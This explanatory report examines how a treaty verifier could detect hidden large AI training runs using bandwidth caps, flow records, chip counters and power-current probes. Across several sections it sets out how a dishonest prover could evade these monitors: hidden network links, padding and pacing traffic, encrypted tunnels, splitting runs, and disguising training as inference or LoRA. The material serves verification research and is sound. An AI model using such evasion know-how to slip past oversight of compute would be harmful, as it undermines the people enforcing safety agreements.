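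The engineering firm Amodo Design has built a slightly different limiter. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that its 2026 prototype uses DPUs to limit bandwidth at each compute tray, the unit that holds a few of a rack's chips. They see the prototype's success as further evidence that such limits are practical, but give no figures for its speed or accuracy.

Data centers may already own much of the hardware for such a limiter, since Patel and Nishball identify the 36 cards for outside traffic in a GB200 rack as BlueField-3 DPUs. The operator would still have to disconnect or restrict the other 72 cards. If each of the 36 cards could send 1 Mb/s, the rack could send 36 Mb/s. To keep the whole rack within 1 Mb/s, the verifier would have to coordinate the cards or limit each one to about 28 kb/s, whereas a single device at the edge of the rack would need only one limit.

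Limiting traffic takes much less processing than recording it. In *Network Traffic Hashing*, Amodo Design tested whether a BlueField-3 could fingerprint every packet, and reached only about 162 Gb/s because the data had to cross the card's memory twice. A limiter doesn't need to process the contents, and at 1 Mb/s it handles very few packets. The firm calculates that a 400 Gb/s link can carry 595 million of the smallest packets per second, whereas a 1 Mb/s link can carry only about 1,500. A very simple processor could keep up with that, and both sides would have less hardware and code to inspect.

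The most transparent option is a connection that can't run faster than the cap. Inspectors would confirm that the operator has removed the fast cables and left only a slow port. This suits Lucid Computing's cap of 1 Gb/s, which is a standard Ethernet speed. It doesn't suit the 1 Mb/s cap as well, because the slowest common Ethernet speed is 10 Mb/s. A 10 Mb/s port alone would slow low-communication training of Llama about 10-fold, compared with 105-fold under the 1 Mb/s cap. A slow port also can't load a model quickly, unlike Scher and Thiergart's two-speed switch.

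### Undeclared links

None of these devices can count traffic that goes around them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that low-communication training of Llama 3.1 405B needs only 13.1 MB/s (about 105 Mb/s) in each direction. Many ordinary wireless adapters can carry that much, and a 1 Gb/s management port can carry almost ten times as much. One extra 800 Gb/s card, which would fit in a spare slot of the Lenovo rack, could carry three-quarters of the traffic for ordinary training. A complete monitor would have to cover every network card and the management networks, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype did not.

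Some transfers don't use a network. A 1 TB drive can hold all of Llama's weights, so a technician who moves drives between pods can deliver a complete update. Inspectors therefore need to track replacement parts as well as cables.

Lucid Computing wants inspectors to open the GPU machines at least once before operation under the cap begins, to look for undeclared network components, especially wireless ones. The enclosures, cameras and spot inspections in its design would help reveal later changes. Shielding could block radio signals, although power, cooling and the declared cables must still pass through it. The company names these measures but leaves a full analysis of physical security to later work.

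Spot inspections work much better against large violations than small ones. Suppose a site has 1,000 pods and the prover has added hidden links to 128 of them, enough to match Llama's training cluster. Inspectors who open 30 pods at random have a 98 percent chance of finding at least one altered pod, if they recognize every hidden link and the prover can't remove the links in time. If only ten pods have hidden links, the chance falls to 26 percent. Ten pods running at Llama's normal speed would still pass 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten in a single visit, inspectors would have to open about 260 pods.

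People may be a better source of evidence about hidden links. Someone has to install and maintain them, and every technician who knows about them could report them. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective for many kinds of agreement, and they cite precedents.

### Loading a model

The 1 Mb/s cap also blocks model loading, which the agreement permits, because Llama's weights would take 75 days to load through it. An operator could load a model once and keep it for months, but would still need an exception to the cap for the first load, new models and some repairs.

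Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest three remedies: judge traffic by its total over a longer period, allow rare bursts, or load models through a server that the verifier trusts. With the fast periods that Scher and Thiergart suggest, Llama's 810 GB would load in only 16 seconds at 400 Gb/s.

The calculations below apply each exception to a Llama pod once every 48 hours, in addition to the normal cap.

| Exception | Extra data the pod can send | What a dishonest prover gains |
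|---|---|---|
| Fast window of one minute, both directions | 3 TB | One full exchange of weights or gradients |
| Fast window of one hour, both directions | 180 TB | The same, plus nearly an hour of ordinary joint training |
| 810 GB at any time, both directions | 810 GB | Low-communication training at 37% of normal speed |
| Fast loading, incoming only | None | New weights from chips elsewhere |
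| Trusted server with a list of approved models | None | Only copies of models on the list |

The allowance that a prover can use at any time is the most dangerous, although it adds the least outgoing data of the three two-way exceptions. The prover can spread the 810 GB over 48 hours at 4.7 MB/s, which is more than a third of the rate that low-communication training needs at full speed. A short window allows more data but forces the prover to send it all at once, which is less useful because two pods that have just exchanged everything they have learned gain little from exchanging it again in the same minute.

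A pod training at Llama's pace completes about 28,000 steps between such windows, compared with 500 between exchanges in the original DiLoCo experiments. Ten pods would have only 11 windows before they reached 10^24 FLOP, and nobody has shown that training at this scale works with so few exchanges. The windows may also add less than they seem to, because the cap already lets an update through every 18 hours if the prover can compress it 100-fold.

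The window also has to be short. During an hour at 400 Gb/s, the pods could train together in the ordinary way at 38 percent of normal speed, and compressing their gradients less than threefold would be enough to reach full speed. Averaged over 48 hours, that hour adds between 0.8 and 2 percent of normal speed. The normal cap already allows low-communication training at about 1 percent, so an hour-long window could double or triple the total.

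Restricting the exception to incoming data blocks most of these routes to joint training, but it still allows reinforcement learning. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* describes a developer who uses 95 percent of its computing power, in monitored data centers, to generate attempts at tasks, and the other 5 percent, in hidden ones, to calculate the weight updates. The attempts leave the monitored data centers as ordinary text. The developer then has to upload each new version of the model to the monitored pods, and according to the article, bandwidth limits should slow this step. With Llama, the cap alone would allow one complete new version every 75 days, while regular incoming windows would allow one every 48 hours. If the developer changed only 1 percent of the weights, the update would be 8.1 GB and would arrive in 18 hours under the cap alone.

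A trusted server can stop the full uploads by comparing each file with a list of approved models before passing it on. This wouldn't need to slow loading much, since Amodo Design's fingerprinting tests show that one ordinary server can keep up with a 400 Gb/s link when packets are at least 1,500 bytes long. If the file matches an approved model exactly, the prover can load it as often as it likes without bringing new training results into the pod. New models are harder to check, because the weights alone don't show how much computation produced them. The server also handles the model weights, one of the prover's most valuable secrets, so the prover would want its own limit on everything that leaves the server.

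The verifier could also require the prover to erase the pod's memory before each load. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* tests a way to prove the erasure. The verifier sends a short starting value, from which the prover calculates enough data to fill its memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them. If the answers are correct, the new data must have replaced the old data. All the memory has to hold the new data at the same time, because otherwise the prover could move its secrets between devices during the test.

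After such a wipe, a secret training run would have to recover its progress through the capped link. In 48 hours that link can bring in only 21.6 GB, or 2.7 percent of the size of Llama's weights. Amodo Design estimates that erasing the working memory of a GB200 tray would take about 43 minutes, or 1.5 percent of a 48-hour cycle. Erasing a tray with 15 TB of disks could take more than 24 hours, leaving it unavailable at least half the time. Wiping therefore suits pods with little or no storage of their own.

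### Existing measurements and business secrets

Cloud providers already measure and limit some traffic, but usually not between groups of AI chips. Amazon's cloud business lets customers limit the speed of up to ten virtual connections within a dedicated line to its network (AWS, 2026). These limits apply in both directions and can be set from 50 Mb/s to 1.6 Tb/s. Even the lowest setting is 50 times the 1 Mb/s cap and would only halve the speed of low-communication training in a Llama pod.

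AWS also reports the traffic on each virtual connection as a percentage of its speed limit. The meter measures traffic before the limiter acts, so its readings can include data that never gets through. A verifier who knows the limit can therefore use them to calculate an upper bound on the traffic that gets through. But these connections link AWS to customers' own premises, and most training traffic never crosses them. If a government and its cloud companies cheat together, the provider's figures are also only the prover's own claims.

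Some AI developers have their own reason to limit outgoing traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that bandwidth limits are part of Anthropic's ASL-3 security measures, which are meant to make a model's weights harder to steal. The slow link that delays loading Llama by 75 days would also delay a thief copying its weights out by 75 days. A developer might therefore accept a limiter more readily than other monitoring equipment.

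Byte totals still reveal something about the business. A Llama pod that sends 17 KB/s of text is generating about 8,000 tokens per second, or nearly 700 million a day, and anyone who knows the price per token can estimate the pod's revenue. Frequent readings would also show when customers are active and when a service fails. Model loading reveals even more, because a transfer of 810 GB suggests 405 billion weights at 16 bits each, and many developers keep secret how many weights their models have.

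The prover can hide most of this by adding meaningless data until the link always runs at the cap. At 125 KB/s, that takes at most 3.9 TB a year in each direction, a trivial amount for a data center. The verifier then learns nothing about demand from the total but still has the same upper limit on joint training. The prover has to disguise model loading separately, for example by padding every model file to the same size. A verifier who trusts the limiter doesn't need the readings, only assurance that the device is in place and that no other link exists.

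## Reconstructing training from flow records with LLMPrism

Flow records show where data went, which even a byte total that both sides trust does not. LLMPrism is the clearest demonstration of how much an observer can reconstruct from these records. Researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud published it in May 2025, and it has been running on a large commercial training platform since October 2024. The platform's customers benefit when it correctly diagnoses their slow jobs, so, unlike a prover hiding a banned training run, they have no reason to disguise their traffic.

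### From flows to a timeline

LLMPrism first groups chips into jobs. If chip A exchanges data with chip B, and B with chip C, all three belong to the same job.

LLMPrism then divides each job's flows into training steps. Chips exchange many flows in quick succession and then pause to compute, so it looks for abrupt changes in the time between flows.

LLMPrism then tells pipeline parallelism from data parallelism by checking whether flow sizes repeat. A pipeline stage repeatedly sends the same quantity of activations to the next stage. For a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B, the activations for a sequence of 8,192 tokens are always 268 MB at 16 bits per number. Gradient flows vary more because the parts of a model differ in size and the software sends their gradients in several portions.

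Finally, LLMPrism sorts each chip's flows by time to rebuild a timeline of when the chip exchanged activations, when it exchanged gradients and when it was computing or waiting. If one chip regularly starts its exchange late, the operator knows where to look for the fault.

In its developers' evaluation, LLMPrism correctly identified every job and every type of parallelism from one minute of flow records. Its timelines were accurate to within 0.3 percent, which would be about 19 milliseconds for a 6.2-second Llama step.

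One minute of records is enough for ordinary training, which completes about ten such steps in that time, but it would rarely be enough for low-communication training. In the Covenant run, participants exchanged updates about every 21 minutes. If pods in a data center did the same and each exchange took a few seconds, a randomly chosen minute would have about a 5 percent chance of containing an exchange. A verifier would need hours of records to find the pattern.

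### Which pods work together

A byte total combines all the jobs that share a link. Konishi and colleagues ran into this when they tried to check their measurements of a large training job against the switch counters in one pod. The traffic between the switches and the servers varied from 255 to 627 GB/s within a few seconds, but it included a smaller job on six other servers. The counters could not show how much each job had contributed.

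Flow records would let a verifier tell training apart from serving users, and would also provide another way to estimate training compute. Suppose each of eight 128-H100 pods sends and receives 8 GB an hour. The pods could be serving images to users or exchanging compressed weight updates. If they were serving images, the flow records would show many transfers to and from users, with more at busy times of day. If they were training, the records might show the same eight pods exchanging large amounts of data with one another every 20 minutes, day and night.

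A verifier with only the byte totals has to assume how much training each byte could support. Over 28 days, the eight pods would send about 43 TB. If training traffic could be cut 10,000-fold, as Scher and Thiergart allow for, that would support at most 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the ban's limit of 10^24. But if the prover had cut traffic by another factor of six, the pods could have reached the limit.

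With flow records, the verifier can instead multiply the speed of the eight pods by the time they spent working together. At Llama's pace, they would perform about 10^24 FLOP in 28 days. The prover can't make this estimate too low by compressing the updates better, but it may be too high for a legitimate service because it assumes that the chips were training the whole time.

The absence of flows may be the strongest evidence in a flow record, because a prover can disguise the purpose of a transfer but can't send data over a monitored link without creating a flow. Two pods with no direct or indirect connection can't be training a model together. In practice, most pods share a router or storage server through which they could exchange updates, so the verifier would also need to limit or examine the traffic through those machines.

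### Byte counts taken every second

A verifier that reads byte counters often enough can sometimes infer which GPUs work together without flow records. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Alibaba Cloud uses to find network faults in a training service with more than 40,000 GPUs. The company can't see how its customers divide up their models, and for privacy, security and stability reasons it won't modify the network software inside their containers to record connections. Instead, it uses the data rate of each network card, measured once a second.

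Chips that hold the same part of the model in different copies have similar cycles of activity, so SkeletonHunter groups network cards whose traffic rises and falls at similar frequencies. It favors groups of equal size and never puts two cards from the same server in one group. The size of a group is the number of copies of the model. In an example with 512 GPUs and groups of eight, the model has eight copies, each spread over 64 GPUs. Small time shifts between bursts of traffic show the order of the pipeline stages, since earlier stages are busy first.

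This information lets SkeletonHunter limit its tests to the connections that a job uses. For 2,048 network cards, this reduced the number of tests per round from about 60,000 to 2,600. Over six months, the system detected 99.3 percent of known network failures. That result is only indirect evidence for the inferred layouts, because it measures how well the system finds faults. It also depends on customer reports, which is how Liu and colleagues learned of missed failures.

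How much a byte count reveals therefore depends on how often the verifier reads it. To detect a regular cycle, the verifier needs more than two readings per cycle. Llama's training steps would require a reading at least every three seconds, so the 15-second readings in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype would be too infrequent. One reading a minute would be enough to detect updates exchanged every 10 minutes, while an hourly total would hide them. A prover that agrees to byte counts but wants to keep its training methods secret should negotiate the reading interval as carefully as the limit.

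Even readings taken every second show only that chips were active at the same time. Two unrelated jobs with the same settings could look like one job, but flow records would show that they never exchanged data.

### What flow records reveal about the prover

The reconstruction that helps a verifier can also expose a developer's methods. This is because a model's architecture and layout determine even the order in which its chips exchange data, according to *Beyond Traffic Matrix*.

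Working backwards from the flows would be fairly simple for Llama. An observer who guesses that each 268 MB pipeline flow contains one sequence of 8,192 tokens at 16 bits per number can divide to get 16,384 numbers per token, which is the model's width. Adding up the gradients from one copy gives the number of weights. The observer can get the length of a step from the timeline and use the chips' usual speed to estimate that each pod processes about 131,000 tokens per step. Multiplying that by the number of copies and steps gives the total amount of training data. A verifier can then calculate training compute from this total and the number of weights.

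The mix of traffic is another clue, because it differs between models. *MonkeyTree* (2026), a system that moves training jobs between chips to reduce congestion, compares two models on 128 GPUs. Data parallelism produced 7.5 times as much network traffic as pipeline parallelism for Llama 3 70B, and 29.4 times as much for GPT-3. A byte total would hide this difference by adding the two kinds of traffic together.

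Recording flows only at the edge of a pod would keep some of this information from the verifier. When copies of a model are spread over several racks, *MonkeyTree* counts one flow into and one flow out of each rack for each group of chips that combine their gradients, however many of those chips the rack contains. The verifier would see that the racks were connected but not how the prover had arranged the chips inside them.

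A further compromise would be to record only how many bytes each pod sends to each of the others in an hour. For 128 pods, that is 16,256 totals, or about 130 KB per hour. The totals would still show which pods exchange enough data to train together, but they would hide individual flow sizes, the length of a training step and the order of the pipeline. Without the regular timing that helps distinguish training from other heavy traffic, the verifier would have to ask the prover to explain any large exchange.

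### Identifying models from wireless traffic

Packet timing and size can reveal the kind of model being trained, even when the packets are encrypted. The evidence comes from federated learning, in which devices such as phones and laptops train copies of a model on their own data and periodically send updates to a server. This resembles low-communication training, but the models are much smaller and the devices weaker.

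In *FLARE*, Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025) connected a small Nvidia computer, a Windows laptop and a MacBook to a server over Wi-Fi. The devices trained either convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, or recurrent networks, which process sequences such as sensor readings. An eavesdropper at the Wi-Fi access point recorded the size, direction and timing of every encrypted packet for about five minutes at a time.

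The researchers tested two descriptions of the same traffic. The broad one summarized packet rates and sizes over the whole period. The detailed one counted packets of each size and recorded the size and timing of the first and last packets. The broad description contains more than a flow record does, but neither description records every packet.

The table gives F1 scores for one of the classifiers. An F1 score combines the share of the classifier's identifications that are correct with the share of actual cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

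| Description of the traffic | Convolutional, familiar models | Recurrent, familiar models | Convolutional, with unfamiliar models | Recurrent, with unfamiliar models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Detailed | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Both combined | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The detailed description performed worse in every case, especially when the test included models the classifier hadn't seen. Adding it to the broad description helped with familiar models but slightly reduced this classifier's scores with unfamiliar ones. A second classifier did better on unfamiliar convolutional networks with both descriptions than with the broad one alone, so packet details can sometimes help. Still, the results suggest that a verifier shouldn't assume more detail makes the answer more reliable.

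The experiment also makes the task easier than it would be in a data center. The convolutional networks learned from images and the recurrent ones from sequences, so the classifier may have partly detected differences in the data or the size of the updates. The experiment also didn't test whether the classifier could distinguish training from inference.

*FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026) repeated the attack on a 5G mobile network, where an eavesdropper can't see individual packets. The base station still broadcasts unencrypted scheduling messages, which show when a device may send or receive data and how much. The network also changes each device's temporary identifier, but *FLINT* used the timing of the messages and correctly matched eight identifiers to three devices.

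FLINT measures how activity is spread over different time scales, how regular the training rounds are, and how one round leads to the next. It distinguished convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers (the type used in large language models) with an average F1 score of 0.93. Using only the regularity of the rounds, it scored 0.91. An adapted version of FLARE's method scored 0.83, or 0.88 after the researchers filled in scheduling messages that the eavesdropper had missed.

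Timing helps because two models of different types can have updates of the same size that take different times to compute, a difference that a byte total would not show. But the method needs to observe several rounds. Without interference, rounds averaged 44 seconds for the convolutional networks and 26 seconds for the recurrent ones, so a five-minute recording contained roughly seven to eleven rounds. At one exchange every 10 minutes, the rate Scher and Thiergart assume for low-communication training, seven rounds would take more than an hour.

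The researchers set FLINT's classifier to reject a recording when its confidence was too low, but it rejected only 11 percent of recordings from unfamiliar models or ordinary background traffic. It assigned the other 89 percent to one of the three types it had been trained to recognize. In a data center, where developers often change their software, such a classifier would give many confident but wrong answers.

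### Changed software, padding and pacing

Software changes can invalidate a traffic pattern even if nobody is trying to cheat. Liu and colleagues warn that their method may group network cards incorrectly when customers use new forms of parallelism or are only debugging their software. Large inference services now move caches between chips, so heavy traffic between the same groups of chips no longer implies training.

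A prover who wants to cheat can also change the pattern by padding transfers with meaningless data so that they look the same size. Shuvo and colleagues tested this by compressing each update where possible and then padding it to either 5 or 10 MB, which hid the size of the updates but left the rhythm of training unchanged. FLINT identified none of the convolutional networks with 5 MB updates, but 85 percent of them with 10 MB updates. It identified every recurrent network at both sizes.

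Pacing hides the rhythm by sending data at a steadier rate. It has little downside in low-communication training, since a Llama pod could spread each update evenly over the ten minutes between exchanges and leave no visible pause. The pod could also split the update into pieces of random size, which would defeat a test based on repeated flow sizes.

Flow records would still show that the pods were exchanging data, unless the prover hid the destinations. The prover could send every update through the shared storage server or an encrypted tunnel, so that all pods appeared to communicate with only one machine. It could also add false connections between unrelated pods, so that LLMPrism's grouping method would combine them into one large job.

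A prover could also stop a run after a week, save the model and resume training later in another group of pods, so the flow records would appear to show two smaller jobs. Scher and Thiergart consider such splitting a serious problem in international verification, because a government can coordinate what look like many separate customers. To connect the two jobs, the verifier would have to follow the saved model through the storage network.

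Padding, unlike pacing, uses up part of a capped prover's traffic allowance, because the meaningless data also counts toward the limit. In the FLINT experiment, padding increased traffic by 14 to 89 percent. With the same overhead, a capped link would have only 53 to 88 percent of its capacity left for real updates, and the secret run would slow down accordingly.

The agreement could forbid padding, tunnels and undeclared software, so that disguising traffic would itself be a violation. Scher and Thiergart describe a more cooperative approach. An inspector first checks the code to confirm that the prover is running permitted work, and records its network activity, power use and other signals as a baseline. The inspector looks at the code again only if later readings differ from the baseline or the prover changes its main software. This gives an honest prover a reason to keep its traffic recognizable,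 but Scher and Thiergart are unsure how stable such patterns would be or whether the inspector could be certain of seeing the code that is actually running.

Only training sends gradients back through a pipeline, so Scher and Thiergart also suggest using network equipment that allows large transfers in only one direction between the groups of chips that hold successive layers. A small return path would still be needed, because each new token has to go back to the first layer before the model can produce the next one. They expect this to require custom equipment and are unsure how easily a prover could evade it.

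### Packet timing in treaty proposals

No published proposal for verifying an AI treaty appears to rely on packet timing alone. Scher and Thiergart's baselines also need other measurements and access to code, because a government could fake most patterns that outsiders can measure. For example, it could add servers gradually to hide the sudden rise in activity across thousands of chips at the start of a training run.

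Baker and colleagues want network taps to intercept the data that chips exchange, so that a verifier can compare it with the prover's declared work. They say it is still an unsolved problem to show, even with all the data exchanged in a cluster, that the chips did only what the prover claimed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses the time when traffic crosses the data center's boundary, but combines each timestamp with a hash of the content, so imitating the timing of an innocent service would not be enough.

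## Workload classifiers tested on disguised training

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart predicted that a state could fool most workload classifiers without losing much performance, for example by making training 20 percent slower so that it looks like inference, but they did not test this experimentally. In 2026, two studies trained classifiers to recognize training and then tried to fool them. One read counters built into the chips and the other measured the electrical current a chip drew, but neither measured traffic between pods.

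### Nine counters read once a second

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. Two of the nine measure how fast data moves between the chip and the rest of its server, the closest the study comes to a byte count.

The study covered 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised, along with 40 inference workloads and 19 others, such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. The hardware ranged from a laptop chip to servers with eight B200 GPUs. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, classified the readings in windows of 5 to 60 seconds. The version meant for real use first separates AI from other work, then training from other AI work. The second step uses only how the readings vary over time,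 not absolute levels of power and memory use.

The number of operations per byte of memory traffic would, on its own, be a poor guide to whether a workload is training. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 settings for work other than training, and in 101 of them this ratio was about the same as in training.

With 30-second windows, the classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time. It recognized 98.9 percent of training and mistook 3.1 percent of other work for training. With one classification every 30 seconds, that error rate would produce about 88 false alarms per chip per day, or 11,000 for a pod of 128. A verifier could require stronger evidence or several alarms in a row. These measures would help less if most of the errors came from one legitimate service that happens to resemble training.

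Reading the counters doesn't noticeably slow the chip. Rahman and Tajdari contrast this with the system in *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which collects detailed measurements of individual kernels, the small programs that make up a GPU job. They put its overhead at 1,200 to 5,300 percent, so a one-minute job would take 13 to 54 minutes.

But the two systems do different jobs. The *Wave* code published by sept-usc checks whether a model used for inference is at least as large, or at most as large, as its operator claims. It doesn't check for training. It could also be used for spot checks, since measuring one request in a thousand would raise the average overhead by only 1 to 5 percent. Monitoring for hidden training has to be continuous, because the prover could train between checks.

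### Disguises the classifier had not seen

The 98.2 percent figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier would handle new disguises, because it had been trained on other runs of the same kinds. Rahman and Tajdari therefore sorted the disguises into 20 families. They trained the classifier on ordinary work and 19 of the families, then tested it on the one left out. On average it was right 92.2 percent of the time, or 95.2 percent without the two families designed by someone who had studied the classifier's inner workings.

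A prover would choose the disguise that the classifier catches least often, though, and the detection rate was below 90 percent for five families. Two of these changed how heavily the chip was used, and the classifier caught 59 percent of one and 80 percent of the other. The other three mixed training with inference. The classifier caught the fewest, 43 percent, in the family that also used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added weights.

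These results also favor the verifier, because the classifier had already learned from similar disguises. The study was a five-round contest, and each round began by testing the existing classifier on new disguises. In the third round, it caught only about half of them. In the fifth, attackers with access to its inner workings evaded it up to 94 percent of the time. After retraining, it caught every disguise it had seen. The side that moved last had the advantage, and under a treaty that side would often be the prover.

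Keeping the classifier secret would help, but *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers secrecy difficult to maintain against states and impossible for agreements that depend on an open mechanism. The verifier could instead store the readings and re-examine them later with a better classifier, so a prover would have to fool future classifiers too. Nine readings a second take up only about 1 GB per chip per year.

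As with byte counts taken on the prover's own servers, all of this assumes that nobody forges the readings, so Rahman and Tajdari want protected hardware to read and sign them. A separate meter can catch some tricks that the counters miss. On a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's reported power with the power measured at the wall plug. The rest of the computer used 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts under some disguises, which kept the main processor busy.

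### The dip at a weight update

Using the verifier's own sensor avoids the problem of forged counters. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took about 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks, and 680 recordings of disguised training. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that weren't in its training data. At 38,000 readings a second, accuracy was still about 95 percent.

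Training stands out mainly when the chip updates the model's weights. Memory speed limits this step, so the arithmetic circuits do less work and the chip briefly draws less current. If the prover mixes LoRA training with inference, the update takes up only about 1 percent of a recording, or 50 milliseconds. The classifier's features describe the whole recording, so the update barely changes them.

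Gargiulo and Kulp added a test for the dip itself:

1. Divide the recording into frames of half a millisecond and calculate the strength of the current in each, which gives about 10,000 values.
2. Smooth the values over 20 milliseconds and find the lowest point.
3. Compare that point with the median of the whole recording. In the LoRA disguise, the current typically fell 68 percent below the median.
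4. Check that more than half of the signal around the dip is below 10 kHz, because an idle chip also draws less current but produces mostly high-frequency noise.

A 68 percent drop that lasts for 1 percent of the recording would barely show in an average, lowering it by less than 0.7 percent. Even a meter that averaged over one second would show a drop of only about 3 percent, and one that took an instantaneous reading every second would miss the drop 19 times out of 20.

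The table gives the share of training that the classifier caught. The ranges are 95 percent intervals across the 17 models. The last column compares training speed with full fine-tuning of the same model and covers only four models.

| Type of disguise | Classifier trained on undisguised work only | Also trained on the other three disguises | Trained on all disguises, tested on unfamiliar models | Loss of training speed |
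|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94–100% | 100% | 100% | None |
| Altered weight updates | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Slowed computation | 74–92% | 100% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Training mixed with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% | 48–56% |
| LoRA mixed with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% | 34–69% |
| The same, with the test for dips | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% | 34–69% |

The test for dips made the largest difference where the classifier was weakest. Gargiulo and Kulp set the test's threshold so that it caused no extra false alarms on their undisguised recordings, but it did cause some on recordings they hadn't used to set the threshold. They also designed the test after seeing this disguise, so a prover who knew about it might find a way around it.

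### What a disguise costs

These results only partly support Scher and Thiergart's claim that spoofing slows training only a little. Every disguise in the second study reduced training speed by more than 20 percent, and the one with the smallest reduction, 28 percent, didn't fool the classifier at all. But Gargiulo and Kulp tried only four types of disguise, and Rahman and Tajdari didn't test custom low-level GPU code, which a state could certainly write.

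A government could also tolerate much larger slowdowns than these. If the disguise cut training speed by 69 percent, a two-month run would take about six and a half months, compared with more than 16 years under the 1 Mb/s cap. The disguise alone won't slow training enough to matter, so a classifier has to detect the disguised run.

Watching for longer can make up for a weak classifier. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a power meter for a whole facility. Training draws more power while the chips compute and less while they exchange data, in a cycle of about one second. To detect this cycle, the meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Only one of eight types of disguise worked well. It hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute recordings, but a full day of readings still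 revealed at least 87 percent of the runs. In small experiments, this disguise required 93 to 267 percent more computation to train a model equally well.

The simulation assumes one dominant run whose chips work in step. Pods that train separately and rarely exchange updates don't have to keep the same rhythm, so their cycles could blur together in the facility's total. Some non-AI work has a similar cycle and would also set off the alarm.

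### Labeled recordings of permitted work

Scher and Thiergart would address this problem with the baselines already described, which an inspector records while checking the code. These recordings are correctly labeled and come from the same chips and software that the verifier will monitor later. A classifier trained elsewhere must handle unfamiliar models, software and sometimes chips, all chosen by a prover who may want to confuse it. Scher and Thiergart think the method could be ready in less than two years. To reduce the risk of leaks, they suggest that inspectors could live on site and have limited contact with their home country.

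Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a version of this idea with a current probe on one H200. The detector learned only from recordings of permitted work (generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle), yet it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained hidden training, under five types of disguise. As a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 short episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

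The same experiment shows that a classifier can perform badly outside the setting it was trained in. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published data and applied them to the new recordings. The classifier trained with examples of disguised training labeled all prompt reading as training. The classifier trained without them made this mistake far less often, but it completely missed a run in which training and inference shared the chip.

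But labeled recordings have their own weaknesses. If the inspector leaves out a permitted task, the detector raises a false alarm almost every time the prover performs it, though the verifier at least notices. A prover who manages to train during the recording can do more damage. When training made up about 5 percent of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed all hidden training of one type and raised no extra alarms on permitted work. Scher and Thiergart's worry that inspectors might not see the real code is therefore serious.

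Recordings also go out of date. A baseline recorded during a few minutes of text generation on one day flagged 29 percent of text generation on other days. Kimpson therefore recommends recording baselines over several sessions, then having the verifier run known training to check that the detector still responds. The experiment used one small model, with 168 million weights. A commercial service runs many models under changing loads, and inspectors would have to record each kind of work.

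An alarm from such a detector means only that the chip is doing something undeclared, since non-AI work set it off as reliably as training did. To check compliance with a ban on large training runs, the verifier would still have to investigate each alarm. Kimpson also didn't test LoRA mixed with inference, the disguise that worked best in both earlier studies.

### From chips to network links

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training spread over several chips, and they credit this partly to the traffic between those chips. These multi-GPU results look like the most relevant ones for network monitoring, but every run took place within a single server, so no data crossed the edge of a pod. None of the nine counters measures NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in a server, so the classifier could have detected only side effects of the traffic between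 chips, such as pauses while the chips waited for data.

The dip in power draw at a weight update has no direct equivalent in network traffic. In the two-node DiLoCo test, a probe on the power cable could in principle have detected 500 weight updates for every exchange that the network meter recorded. A probe could also detect training inside a single pod, where the traffic never reaches the meter.

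Byte counts are less vulnerable to slowing down training or mixing it with inference. These changes can make the current look less like training, but they don't make the gradients any smaller, so the ceiling on training compute per byte stays the same. Partial fine-tuning such as LoRA is difficult for both methods because it leaves a short trace in the current and sends few bytes.

Energy totals have much the same problem as byte counts, which don't reveal the amount of computation per byte. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), the verifier knows how much energy a machine used but not how much each operation took. The paper calculates from measurements on A100 chips that a prover could hide up to 1.16 times the computation that the machine could perform at full speed in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might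 use a faster format.

Rerunning the declared work and adding other restrictions reduces the figure to 0.059. Llama's 16,384 H100s could perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP a year at their rated speed. If the same figure applied to them, the prover could still hide about 3 × 10^25 FLOP a year, or 30 times the ban's threshold.

Measuring current in fine detail would also require far more equipment than counting bytes. A pod of 128 chips needs one meter on its outside link but might need 128 current probes, each protected against tampering. The recordings could also expose business secrets, since Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that recovered the architecture and weights of neural networks from physical signals. A prover would therefore have reason to insist that the probes' raw data never leave the building.

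## Network taps that record content for later checks

Even detailed measurements of traffic or power can still miss disguised training. Baker and colleagues consider workload classification from such measurements too coarse to fully complete any part of verification. To learn which model ran and on what data, a verifier needs evidence about the content of the traffic. Network taps copy the traffic on a link so that the verifier can check samples later.

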